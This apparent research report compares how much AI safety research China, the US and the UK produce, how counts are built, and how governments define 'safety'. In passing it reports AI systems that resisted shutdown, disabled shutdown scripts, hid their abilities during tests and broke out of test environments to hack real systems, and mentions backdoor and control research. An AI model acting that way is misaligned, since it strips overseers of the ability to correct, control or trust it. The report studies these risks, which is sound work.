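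The revision barely changed the 2024 ratio between the two countries, from 2.5 to 2.4, so it can't explain the 2025 reversal by itself. But it shows that HAI's country figures can change a good deal for reasons unrelated to who is doing research. A separate count from the conference papers would therefore be valuable.

### Counts that begin with a list of laboratories

Several narrow counts start with a list of institutions and collect what those institutions have published. A group that isn't on the list appears only if it co-writes a paper with one that is. If the list has no Chinese institutions, the count will contain almost no Chinese research. It would be circular to treat that result as evidence that China does little safety research.

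The practice goes back to early attempts to catalogue the field. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* covered research on the safety of transformative AI, AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. One of its creators explained there that the best way to find papers was to ask safety organisations what they had produced and to follow references in review articles. Both methods lead mainly to people already known in the field.

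The inclusion rule tended to skew the count in the same direction. The same creator called some papers by Hendrycks, a prominent American safety researcher, "very borderline" because people would have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Under such a rule, whether an experiment counted could depend on why someone did it. The rule would probably have excluded a Chinese researcher who studied the same problem for practical reasons.

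Delaney and colleagues included a paper if one of the three companies they studied published it on its website, or if the first author worked at one of them. This suited their purpose of finding out what the leading developers were doing so that other funders could do something else, but their 80 papers aren't a representative sample of safety research worldwide.

A more recent post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* by Lennart Finke, covers the same three companies. Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model classify the titles. He left out other companies because they don't keep such tidy lists of publications and because he considered them less important. He also wrote that people he knew commonly ranked companies by their commitment to safety, with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom. He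 couldn't test that part of the ranking because he collected no publications from those companies.

Even a count of three companies can miss a lot. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which Finke hadn't searched.

Strauss and colleagues studied a longer list of institutions, with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They took generative AI papers from OpenAlex, added material from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also reused Delaney and colleagues' dataset, so choices made for the older study carried over into theirs.

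They concluded that research on AI governance, in which they include technical safety work, is "highly concentrated within a handful" of companies. Their evidence on influence is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, even after dividing credit among a paper's authors. But the researchers compared only 11 institutions, which they chose in advance, and left out even Tsinghua. Their comparisons can't show that the field as a whole is concentrated.

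Such a list leaves out most safety papers on the broad count, since ETO's figures suggest that the 11 institutions account for no more than about 7% of them. Seven of the 11 appear in ETO's lists of leading organisations or companies, with 2,768 safety papers between them. The other four can't have more than about 900, or they would be on those lists too. Strauss and colleagues studied only generative AI, where the share may be higher.

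Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they used every paper from the field's two main conferences, so anyone whose paper was accepted could appear. They found no equivalent peer-reviewed conferences for safety, so they started from an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work by 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers identified from earlier surveys of the field. Although the existing collection could include researchers from anywhere, the additions could come only from laboratories and researchers mentioned in those surveys.

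Lists also affect estimates of how many people work in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) adds up the staff of known safety organisations and counts the equivalent of 620 full-time technical researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 12 conferences by keyword and found 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety, 1,233 of whom had written at least two. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of these authors work on safety only part-time and the conference papers cover several years. Still, the staff count evidently leaves out many people who do safety research at ordinary universities.

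Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from the conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, rather than starting from a list of laboratories, and had a language model check the results. They left out preprints partly because they would have had to find them through networks of known authors, which would have distorted a study of those same networks.

The choice of conferences can also introduce bias. Roytburg and Miller include the American and European regional meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but not the Asia-Pacific one. This is a much smaller problem than leaving out a whole country's institutions, because researchers from anywhere can submit to the American and European meetings.

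### The case for starting with well-known laboratories

Using these lists is defensible because much of the research on alignment and severe risks comes from a small number of groups. Searching those groups' websites is also a quick way to find work that never reaches a journal or conference.

A count limited to peer-reviewed papers would, for example, miss almost all research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists work on the subject from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and AI companies. None of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly. This list, too, is mainly a selection from well-known groups, so it can't show whether anyone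 else was writing about safety cases.

The conference count has similar gaps. It includes only nine papers on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The UK institute and Redwood Research, an American non-profit, have both worked on control.

Delaney and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies might leave some of their safety research unpublished. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Details of a defence could help people who want to get around it. Researchers may also not want to spend time writing a paper.

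These are good reasons to include the well-known laboratories, but they don't justify leaving everyone else out. Chinese groups can also publish preprints and post work on their own websites, and a search limited to American and British sites won't find that work either. A better method would be to search for papers and posts by topic, in both Chinese and English, and only then check where the authors work.

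The conference data could show how much the lists miss within peer-reviewed research. Each paper has a score for how central safety is to it, so one could calculate the listed groups' share of the highest-scoring papers. If that share were 60% or 70% instead of 16%, a list of well-known laboratories would represent the core of the field fairly well, but not the rest. If it stayed close to 16%, most of the core research at these conferences would also come from groups that the list-based counts leave out.

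## How much does China publish on the safety of frontier AI?

Chinese researchers released 57 papers on the safety of frontier AI in April 2026, nearly four times the monthly average of two years earlier. The count is by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. Concordia searches for Chinese research directly, so it includes work missing from counts based on lists of American and British laboratories.

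| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 (average) | 6 |
| Half-year to May 2024 (average) | nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The two averages are from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives that edition's figures for the two single months.

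Concordia wants Chinese and foreign developers to cooperate on safety, and that case is easier to make if Chinese research is serious, so it isn't a neutral observer. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to San Francisco to brief OpenAI's staff (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Others can still check the papers and selection rules behind its 2024 count, because it put them in a database.

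### Which papers Concordia counts

In 2024, Concordia included papers and preprints that had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and studied frontier models. It defined frontier models as large general-purpose models and specialised models that could be dangerous, such as those for bioengineering. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 qualified, but GPT-3 wasn't advanced enough.

This makes Concordia's count far narrower than ETO's. Concordia's averages imply about 130 papers over 13 months. ETO's growth figures imply about 1,600 Chinese safety papers in 2023, so Concordia's papers are less than a tenth of China's output by ETO's count. Concordia acknowledges that its rule excludes many safety papers about smaller models.

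Concordia uses "frontier" to describe the model, not the severity of the possible harm. It therefore includes work on watermarking AI-written text and detecting deepfakes, which has little to do with losing control of an AI system. It leaves out work on securing data, model weights and computing facilities, but includes work on attacks that make a model misbehave.

More papers also meet a fixed threshold as technology improves. A researcher who tested attacks on a small image classifier in 2022 might test the same kind of attack on a large language model in 2026, and only the second paper would count. If Concordia has kept its 2024 threshold, some of the growth since then comes from researchers using newer models, not from more interest in severe risks.

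Concordia's criteria for a Chinese group also differ slightly from the affiliation rules of other counts. Its 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. It also includes ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, although the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. A count by office location would credit ByteDance's papers to the United States, and a count by company headquarters would do the same for Microsoft's.

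### Who writes the papers

Concordia's 2026 report identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. It is less prominent in ETO's broad count, where it isn't among the ten leading organisations and so has at most 326 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, less than 5% of China's total.

Concordia's 2024 report listed 11 key groups. The last two or three names on a paper usually belong to the senior researchers who guided the work, so a group qualified if at least one of its researchers appeared there on three or more papers. At least seven of the groups were at universities: three at Tsinghua and Fudan combined, two at Peking University and two at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The others included ByteDance, Microsoft Research Asia and Shanghai AI Lab.

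The rise from 11 groups to 28 is weaker evidence of growth than it looks. If the threshold is still three papers, more groups will pass it whenever existing researchers publish more, even if nobody new enters the field. The number can also fall while research is growing. Concordia listed 13 groups in October 2023 but only 11 the following spring, because it had made the test stricter.

Concordia also tried to judge the quality of these groups. In eight of the 11, a senior researcher had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. These honours are good evidence that capable people have taken up the subject, but most are probably for earlier work on other topics. Concordia calls the measures "incomplete and lagging".

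### What Chinese researchers study

Alignment was the most common subject in Concordia's 2024 collection. The table gives an example from each of its main categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Fudan University used an evolutionary method to make AI agents follow social norms |
| Robustness | Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in agents that shop online and use software tools |
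| Misuse and other wider risks | Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for misuse of AI in chemistry |
| Evaluation | Tianjin University's OpenEval tests models for power-seeking and self-awareness |
| Interpretability | Peking University decoded a language model's representation of beliefs from its internal activity |

Many of these subjects would be familiar to an American or British alignment researcher. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included ByteDance's paper on unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) in a list of the best safety papers of 2023. Some of the work is partly specific to China. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab, tests models against both common standards of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

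Concordia found few Chinese papers on interpretability from 2024, but interpretability is the largest safety topic in the count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, with 28% of the papers. This is partly because much interpretability work uses models too small to qualify under Concordia's rules. For example, Concordia would not have counted a Chinese study of GPT-2, a small model that many interpretability researchers use.

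It is unclear whether the gap has closed since then. Access to models shouldn't be the obstacle, since interpretability researchers need a model's weights and Chinese companies release many of theirs. But the recent work highlighted in Concordia's newsletter is mostly about testing for dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety in China #23* covers papers on the safety of protein models and on whether AI agents can copy themselves, and *AI Safety in China #24* covers benchmarks for hacking. The newsletter selects interesting examples, so it can't show what share of papers is on each topic. Each conference paper already has a topic, so sorting those papers by country would show the shares, at least for accepted papers.

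### Has China grown faster than the rest of the field?

Chinese output on frontier safety has grown quickly, but so has output elsewhere. Concordia's monthly count of Chinese papers rose about sixfold from mid-2023 to June 2025. Over nearly the same period, frontier safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences rose from 101 a year to 744, or just over sevenfold. These figures don't suggest that China's share of the field has increased, but they are too rough to rule it out.

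Concordia's count includes preprints that no conference has accepted, and a paper usually appears at a conference months after its authors first post it. The conference count covers all countries, including China, so it doesn't measure the rest of the world's output alone.

The latest monthly figures are also noisy. If papers appear independently of one another, chance makes a monthly count vary by roughly its square root, which is 6 for the 36 papers in June 2025 and about 7.5 for the 57 in April 2026. The underlying rate could therefore have grown by anywhere from 4% to 140% between those months. Conference deadlines add more noise because researchers tend to post many papers around the same time.

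The rise since early 2024 is much better established, because the starting figure is an average over six months. Allowing for chance, the rate in April 2026 was between 2.7 and 5.3 times that starting average. The central estimate of 3.8 times equals growth of just over 80% a year. On ETO's broad count, China's output grew by an average of about 36% a year from 2019 to 2024.

No count by the same rules exists for the United States, so Concordia's figures can't show which country does more frontier safety research. They also can't show that China produces most of the field's work. At 57 papers a month, China's yearly total would be 684, but that isn't comparable with the 744 conference papers from 2025, because it includes papers that conferences will reject or never receive, while the 744 all passed review.

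Researchers could make a real comparison in two fairly easy ways. They could apply Concordia's rules to papers with a substantial American contribution from the same months, or they could match the titles in Concordia's database with the conference team's list of 2,328 papers. The second method would give a minimum for China's share of accepted frontier safety papers.

### Why so much of the research comes from universities

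Part of the explanation applies to Chinese AI research in general, not just to safety. A report on AI research, which Caixin describes in *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), found that universities and public institutes are the main contributors to the field in mainland China. A few leading companies and newer laboratories have a lot of influence there, but American companies take part in a wider range of research. One would therefore expect Chinese safety papers to come mostly from universities too.

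Paper counts also favour universities in every country, and most safety papers at the three main conferences have no visible link to a well-known safety group or developer. China differs more clearly from the United States and Britain in its organisations outside universities. Those two countries have specialised non-profits, such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and large safety teams at several developers. At most eight of the 28 key Chinese groups listed by Concordia are outside universities, and those include state-backed institutes as well as companies.

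Nick Corvino blames a lack of money and jobs in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. According to EconoTimes, he argued that independent safety researchers in China have few full-time jobs to apply for and "basically no money". Commercial safety firms need paying customers to survive, which tends to rule out research that no company needs yet.

China has substantial charitable giving. The Institute for Philanthropy at Tsinghua University and the research firm Yishan Data estimated that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. The £27 million first round of Britain's Alignment Project would be less than 2% of that research money, but nobody has published how much of the money goes to AI safety. Companies gave 77% of all donations, so wealthy individuals who care about severe AI risks, like those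 who built up the field in America, would be less typical among Chinese donors.

Foreign non-profits can't simply send grants to researchers in China. Under the Overseas NGO Law, they have to either register an office there or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. If they use a partner, the funds have to pass through its bank account, with separate accounts for the project. Universities are much better placed to act as partners than small independent groups, so the rule probably channels foreign support towards universities. China also amended its Charity Law in 2023 to state that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino thinks that the rules and the funding structure together favour work inside established institutions.

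This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The count of key groups is based on who publishes, and doesn't measure how many people work on safety or show who pays them. A company could have a large safety team that publishes nothing, and a university laboratory could write many safety papers using government grants awarded for other subjects.

The state could fill some of the gap. By 2024, Chinese experts had discussed minimum funding levels for AI safety research. A group of prominent researchers and policy advisers has set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expect it to face "substantial domestic challenges".

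### Few Chinese developers publish safety tests

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed what nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, disclosed when they released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
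|---|---|---|
| Published result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – of which at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None | 813 | 94.9% |

For 22 of the 31 models with a result, the public could use the model before it could see the result.

This measures disclosure and shows very little about how much safety research China does. The companies may have tested their models privately. If a university publishes tests of a company's model, that counts as research but not as disclosure by the company. A company can also publish a routine test score without doing any research.

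The 3.6% figure is also a poor measure of how companies treat their most important models. It covers about 95 releases per company in less than six years, so many must be small variants or updates. A company that publishes full results for its flagship model but nothing for 19 smaller versions would score 5%. Many of the older releases also came out before developers anywhere routinely published such tests. It would be more informative to count only each company's most capable model from each year, and to do the same for American companies.

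Even so, 813 releases with no disclosure are too many for small variants alone to explain. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies apply the methods that Chinese universities publish.

### How much do missing Chinese-language papers matter?

Some researchers think international counts understate Chinese safety work because they miss what is published only in Chinese. ETO's count certainly does, because of its language rule and the China-based journals it no longer covers.

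The language rule alone probably has a modest effect. In the older version of ETO's corpus that Schoeberl and colleagues searched, about 4% of AI papers had no English text. China had 38% of the AI papers in that corpus, so even if all the papers without English were Chinese, they would be only about a tenth of China's output. If the same share of China's safety papers had no English text, including them would add about 800 papers to its 6,772.

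The missing journals could affect China's count much more. China's share of AI papers is 25% in the current corpus, down from 38% in the older one. The table shows how many safety papers China would have if missing journals explained some or all of that drop, assuming safety papers are as common in those journals as in the rest of China's AI research.

| Part of the drop due to missing journals | Chinese safety papers |
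|---|---|
| None | 6,772 |
| Half | about 9,300 |
| All | about 12,500 |

The last figure would put China slightly ahead of the United States, which has 11,829. It is very unlikely to be right, because missing journals can't explain the whole drop. Safety papers may also be rarer in domestic Chinese journals. Still, the American lead on the broad count depends more on the missing journals than the published figures suggest. Reading a few hundred AI papers from a Chinese database would show how common safety research is there.

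The same argument is weaker for frontier safety. The leading groups on Concordia's list submit to international conferences, which publish in English, and usually post their preprints in English too. Databases are more likely to miss reports from Chinese institutes outside universities. For example, *AI Safety in China #24* describes a long report on AI safety and tests of coding models, both from a major state-affiliated think tank.

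### Does the research affect what Chinese companies build?

The SemiAnalysis review and the think tank's own tests could support the view that China publishes many safety papers but its companies ignore them. In those tests, most of the coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use for hacking. The think tank acknowledged that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

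Beliefs about how capable AI will become may also play a part. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but not to go far beyond them. If so, they would have less reason to use research on controlling systems much more capable than people. But jacquesthibs also notes that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests that at least some companies have bigger ambitions.

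However, researchers at ByteDance and Tencent's WeChat had contributed to frontier safety papers by 2024, so companies were already doing some of the work. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from gaming their goals, and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

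These examples show that some Chinese companies now take safety more seriously, but not that university research is the reason. Regulators, customers and foreign competitors could all have the same effect. One way to find out would be to check which safety methods and benchmarks Chinese developers use in the technical reports for their main models. If the reports regularly cite work from Tsinghua, Fudan or Shanghai AI Lab, the research has some influence. SALAD-Bench, a set of questions from Shanghai AI Lab that covers weapons, hacking and manipulation, would be a good test case because a company could easily run it on a new model.

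## Do countries mean the same thing by "AI safety"?

Governments use "AI safety" to mean different things, although their researchers often study the same problems. Chinese officials use one word for censoring AI output, protecting data and keeping AI under human control. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes in 2025, and the European Union prefers the term "trustworthy AI". A count of safety papers would include different papers, and so favour different countries, depending on which official definition it used.

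### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, "safety" usually refers to accidents and unintended harm, and "security" to deliberate attacks. Chinese readers have to tell from context which one a text is about, and often it is about both. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the ChinAI newsletter, uses both words, as in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

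Official translations aren't consistent either. The English name of TC260, the main Chinese standards body for AI safety, is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. Its best-known document on AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Both Chinese names use the word *anquan*, which is translated as "security" in the first and "safety" in the second.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that is hard to express in Chinese because both names naturally translate the same way. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, describes the change in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), giving the old name in Chinese and English but the new one only in English.

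The ambiguity could affect counts that rely on keywords. A Chinese author who translates *anquan* as "security" would write "AI security" in an English abstract. Azmi and colleagues searched for "AI safety" or "safe AI", so they would miss that paper and may have understated China's share, which they put at 8%. Adding "AI security" to the query would show which countries' shares rise. A search for *anquan* in a Chinese database would overcount, because it would also find papers on ordinary cybersecurity.

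### What China's official framework covers

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and has revised the framework every September since. It released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework isn't binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

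TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inherent risks, from flaws in the technology | False answers, weak safeguards, bias, poor explainability, leaks of personal data, models that deceive testers |
| Application risks, from how people use it | AI agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
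| Secondary risks, from its wider effects | Harm to society, the environment and ethical norms, AI escaping human control |

Content control appears in several places. For example, a model might produce illegal information because attackers trick it or because its training data is unsuitable. Illegal information in Chinese law includes political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, so a censorship filter is a safety measure in this sense. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Communist Party's focus on "information content" as "unwavering".

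The framework lists many data security risks, including poisoned training data and models that give out false information about individuals. It also counts foreign export controls as a risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Few, if any, Western definitions of AI safety cover export controls.

Other entries would be familiar to any alignment researcher. The framework describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of test environments and hacked real systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. Yet the framework is also partly an industrial policy, and it makes innovation and development the "first priority".

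These concerns have become more prominent. According to Wen, the 2024 version covered inherent and application risks, the 2025 version added secondary risks, and the 2026 version focuses more on agents that carry out tasks on their own.

### What Chinese officials mean by "loss of control"

The usual Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), has a wider everyday meaning than the English phrase has in alignment research. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it can mean that a machine isn't working as its rules or users require, or that people can no longer manage the machine. TC260 uses the word both for AI agents that misbehave and for a single faulty robot in a group. A keyword count of Chinese papers on loss of control would therefore include some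 ordinary robotics papers.

Similar doubts apply to speeches. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke at China's World AI Conference about the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, identifies this as his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as researchers understand it. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves. But this is weak evidence, because TC260's category of inherent risks also includes bias, leaks of personal data and the export controls.

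China may not have settled on a position yet. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks AI safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Xi told his American hosts in September that AI must stay under human control. The same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

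CAICT's own ranking of risks explains some of the caution. In a 58-page report from November 2025, which *AI Safety in China #24* summarises, CAICT ranked risks by how severe they would be, how likely they are and how mature the technology is:

- Severe risks that are likely and already present in today's systems are a high priority.
- Data leaks by chatbots are a medium priority, because they are likely but less severe.
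- Loss of control over human-level AI is a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term.

The ranking depends heavily on the forecast. Someone who expected human-level AI within three years could use the same method and put loss of control near the top. CAICT made its forecast ten months before TC260 described models that had escaped from tests and hacked real systems. Although CAICT ranked loss of control "medium-to-low" in 2025, it still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

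### New names in Britain and the United States

Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, while the United States used neither word when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. CAICT describes the renamed centre as the US government's main contact point for the AI industry, with a role in testing commercial systems and doing joint research on them.

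The British change also concerned subject matter. In announcing it, the government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. CAICT sees this as a move from broad concerns to practical applications.

The word "safety" still appears in American law. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which sets rules for the most advanced models. The new federal name therefore reflects one administration's priorities more than American usage in general.

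China was setting up its own counterpart around the same time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris in February 2025. France called the summit the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called the first one, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Safety comes before development in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

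### Trustworthy AI in Europe

"Trustworthy AI" is broader than safety and puts more weight on people's rights. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for it:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being
- accountability

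Safety is therefore only half of one of the seven requirements. A paper on biased hiring software would be central to this list, while one on whether a model resists shutdown would come under oversight or safety.

The EU uses narrower language for the most powerful models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the "Safety and Security" chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI covers only models with "systemic risk", whose developers have to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life.

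The phrase "trustworthy AI" is also used outside Europe. Toney and Probasco took their 13 search terms for it from an American government framework, and the latest framework from China's TC260 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The word "trustworthy" in a title is therefore weak evidence of where a paper comes from.

### Do researchers study what their governments emphasise?

Countries often mean different things by "AI safety". China's TC260 framework lists bias and poor explainability among its risks, but Chinese researchers account for only 1.5% of authorship in the general fairness papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected, and Concordia AI found few Chinese papers on interpretability in 2024. The framework covers risks that officials want companies to manage, and universities have other reasons for choosing their subjects.

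Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute studies hackers and weapons, as its name suggests, but it also funds alignment research through its Alignment Project. It is harder to tell whether renaming the American institute made any difference, because the conference count of frontier safety papers isn't broken down by country.

Ministries may still influence research through grants, which give applicants a reason to use the official term. If American applicants now write "security" or "reliability" where they used to write "safety", a keyword count would show a fall in American safety research even if nobody had changed subject. Comparing paper titles from the same research groups before and after 2025 would show whether this has happened.

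### Where the meanings are getting closer

Some Chinese safety tests would fit easily into the British institute's work. PACEbench, by researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and two other institutions, tested whether seven leading models could hack into computers. The researchers thought earlier tests were too easy or artificial, so they built networks of several machines, left the models to find the vulnerable ones, and added real defences. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the models managed some simple attacks, did much worse on the networks, and never got past defences such as web application firewalls. The 2025 results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the test shows that the lab was studying the same danger as its foreign counterparts.

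Researchers like these now have a bigger role in setting standards. In March 2026, TC260 created a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. His four deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and an information security testing centre. TC260's published priorities for 2026 include agents, safety guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people. None is specifically about loss of control, though work on agents could include it.

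In February 2026, CAICT also added deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark. Such plans don't always lead to results. According to ChinAI, the original 2024 benchmark covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but the early 2025 update reported only on hallucination (false statements by a model). The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of the new subjects.

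Researchers from China and the West have also agreed on joint texts. Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an expert to advise on the first *International AI Safety Report*. The Chinese edition, *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee and translates "safety" as *anquan*. The Singapore Consensus goes further by setting out what the field should study. Singapore organised the first two meetings behind it, in April 2025 and May 2026. According to Casper and Mindermann, the meetings were meant to increase public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps up with AI's capabilities.

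These texts are good evidence that leading Chinese and Western researchers can agree on a list of problems, but weaker evidence about the countries as a whole, because the organisers chose the participants and some of the same people appear repeatedly. Zeng, for instance, also led a report for China's World Internet Conference with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The report warned of risks to human survival and proposed a system for halting dangerous experiments, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention AI safety.

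### Why Chinese companies often treat safety as compliance

Chinese companies must pass a safety assessment and register with the authorities before they launch a generative AI service for the public, and they must label what it produces. A company's safety team therefore has plenty of legal work to do before it works on deception or loss of control.

CAICT found the same emphasis in benchmarks. Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but the Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while the foreign ones more often cover frontier risks and malicious intentions.

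Officials talk about testing in similar terms. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, identifies gaps in "compliance" testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Another official describes a system of company self-assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Either kind of test could catch a deceptive model, but only if the requirements included checking for deception.

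The examples in CAICT's 2026 report fit this pattern. The report uses Alibaba, which has compliance rules for personal data, content, models and intellectual property, to show how a company can define its legal limits. Its example of preparing for frontier risks is OpenAI, which restricts the release of models with dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers and names a frontier safety framework for each of the five Western ones, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

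The contrast is only partial. By July 2025, 18 Chinese companies had described their practices under a set of voluntary safety commitments, one of which covers frontier safety research. Companies can also sign up for CAICT's tests, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, but CAICT has usually published the results without naming the models. A developer could therefore have tested a model's safety and still appear to have disclosed nothing about it. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks, so compliance may come to include them.

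### The split between ethics and safety in Western research

In the West, different communities tend to study bias and loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated the two as separate fields, as did Roytburg and Miller. A Western researcher may therefore call a paper on discrimination "ethics" and never use the word "safety", even though ETO would count it as safety research.

Chinese official texts don't make this division. TC260 puts discrimination and the deception of testers in the same group of risks. CAICT covers both in one chapter, citing an OpenAI model that resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests and a lawsuit over age discrimination by hiring software from the American company Workday.

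There is so little Chinese work on general fairness that safety researchers there may have few people on the ethics side to connect with, so we can't conclude that they have ended the split. A better test would be how often Chinese researchers who publish on frontier safety also publish on bias, compared with their American counterparts.

### Six papers under four definitions

The table applies four definitions to six typical papers. Under ETO's definition, a paper has to be mainly about making AI systems work without harmful side effects. Concordia requires an advanced model and a substantial Chinese contribution, so the authors are assumed to be Chinese. The Chinese framework and the British institute have no rules for counting papers, so the table uses the risks TC260 lists and the subjects the institute studies or funds.

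| Paper | ETO | Concordia | TC260's framework | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence against jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing banned political topics | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | No |
| A test for bias in AI hiring tools | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A way to train a model without exposing personal data | Usually not | No | Yes | Probably not |
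| A study of how a language model works inside | Yes | Only if the model is advanced enough | Yes | Probably |
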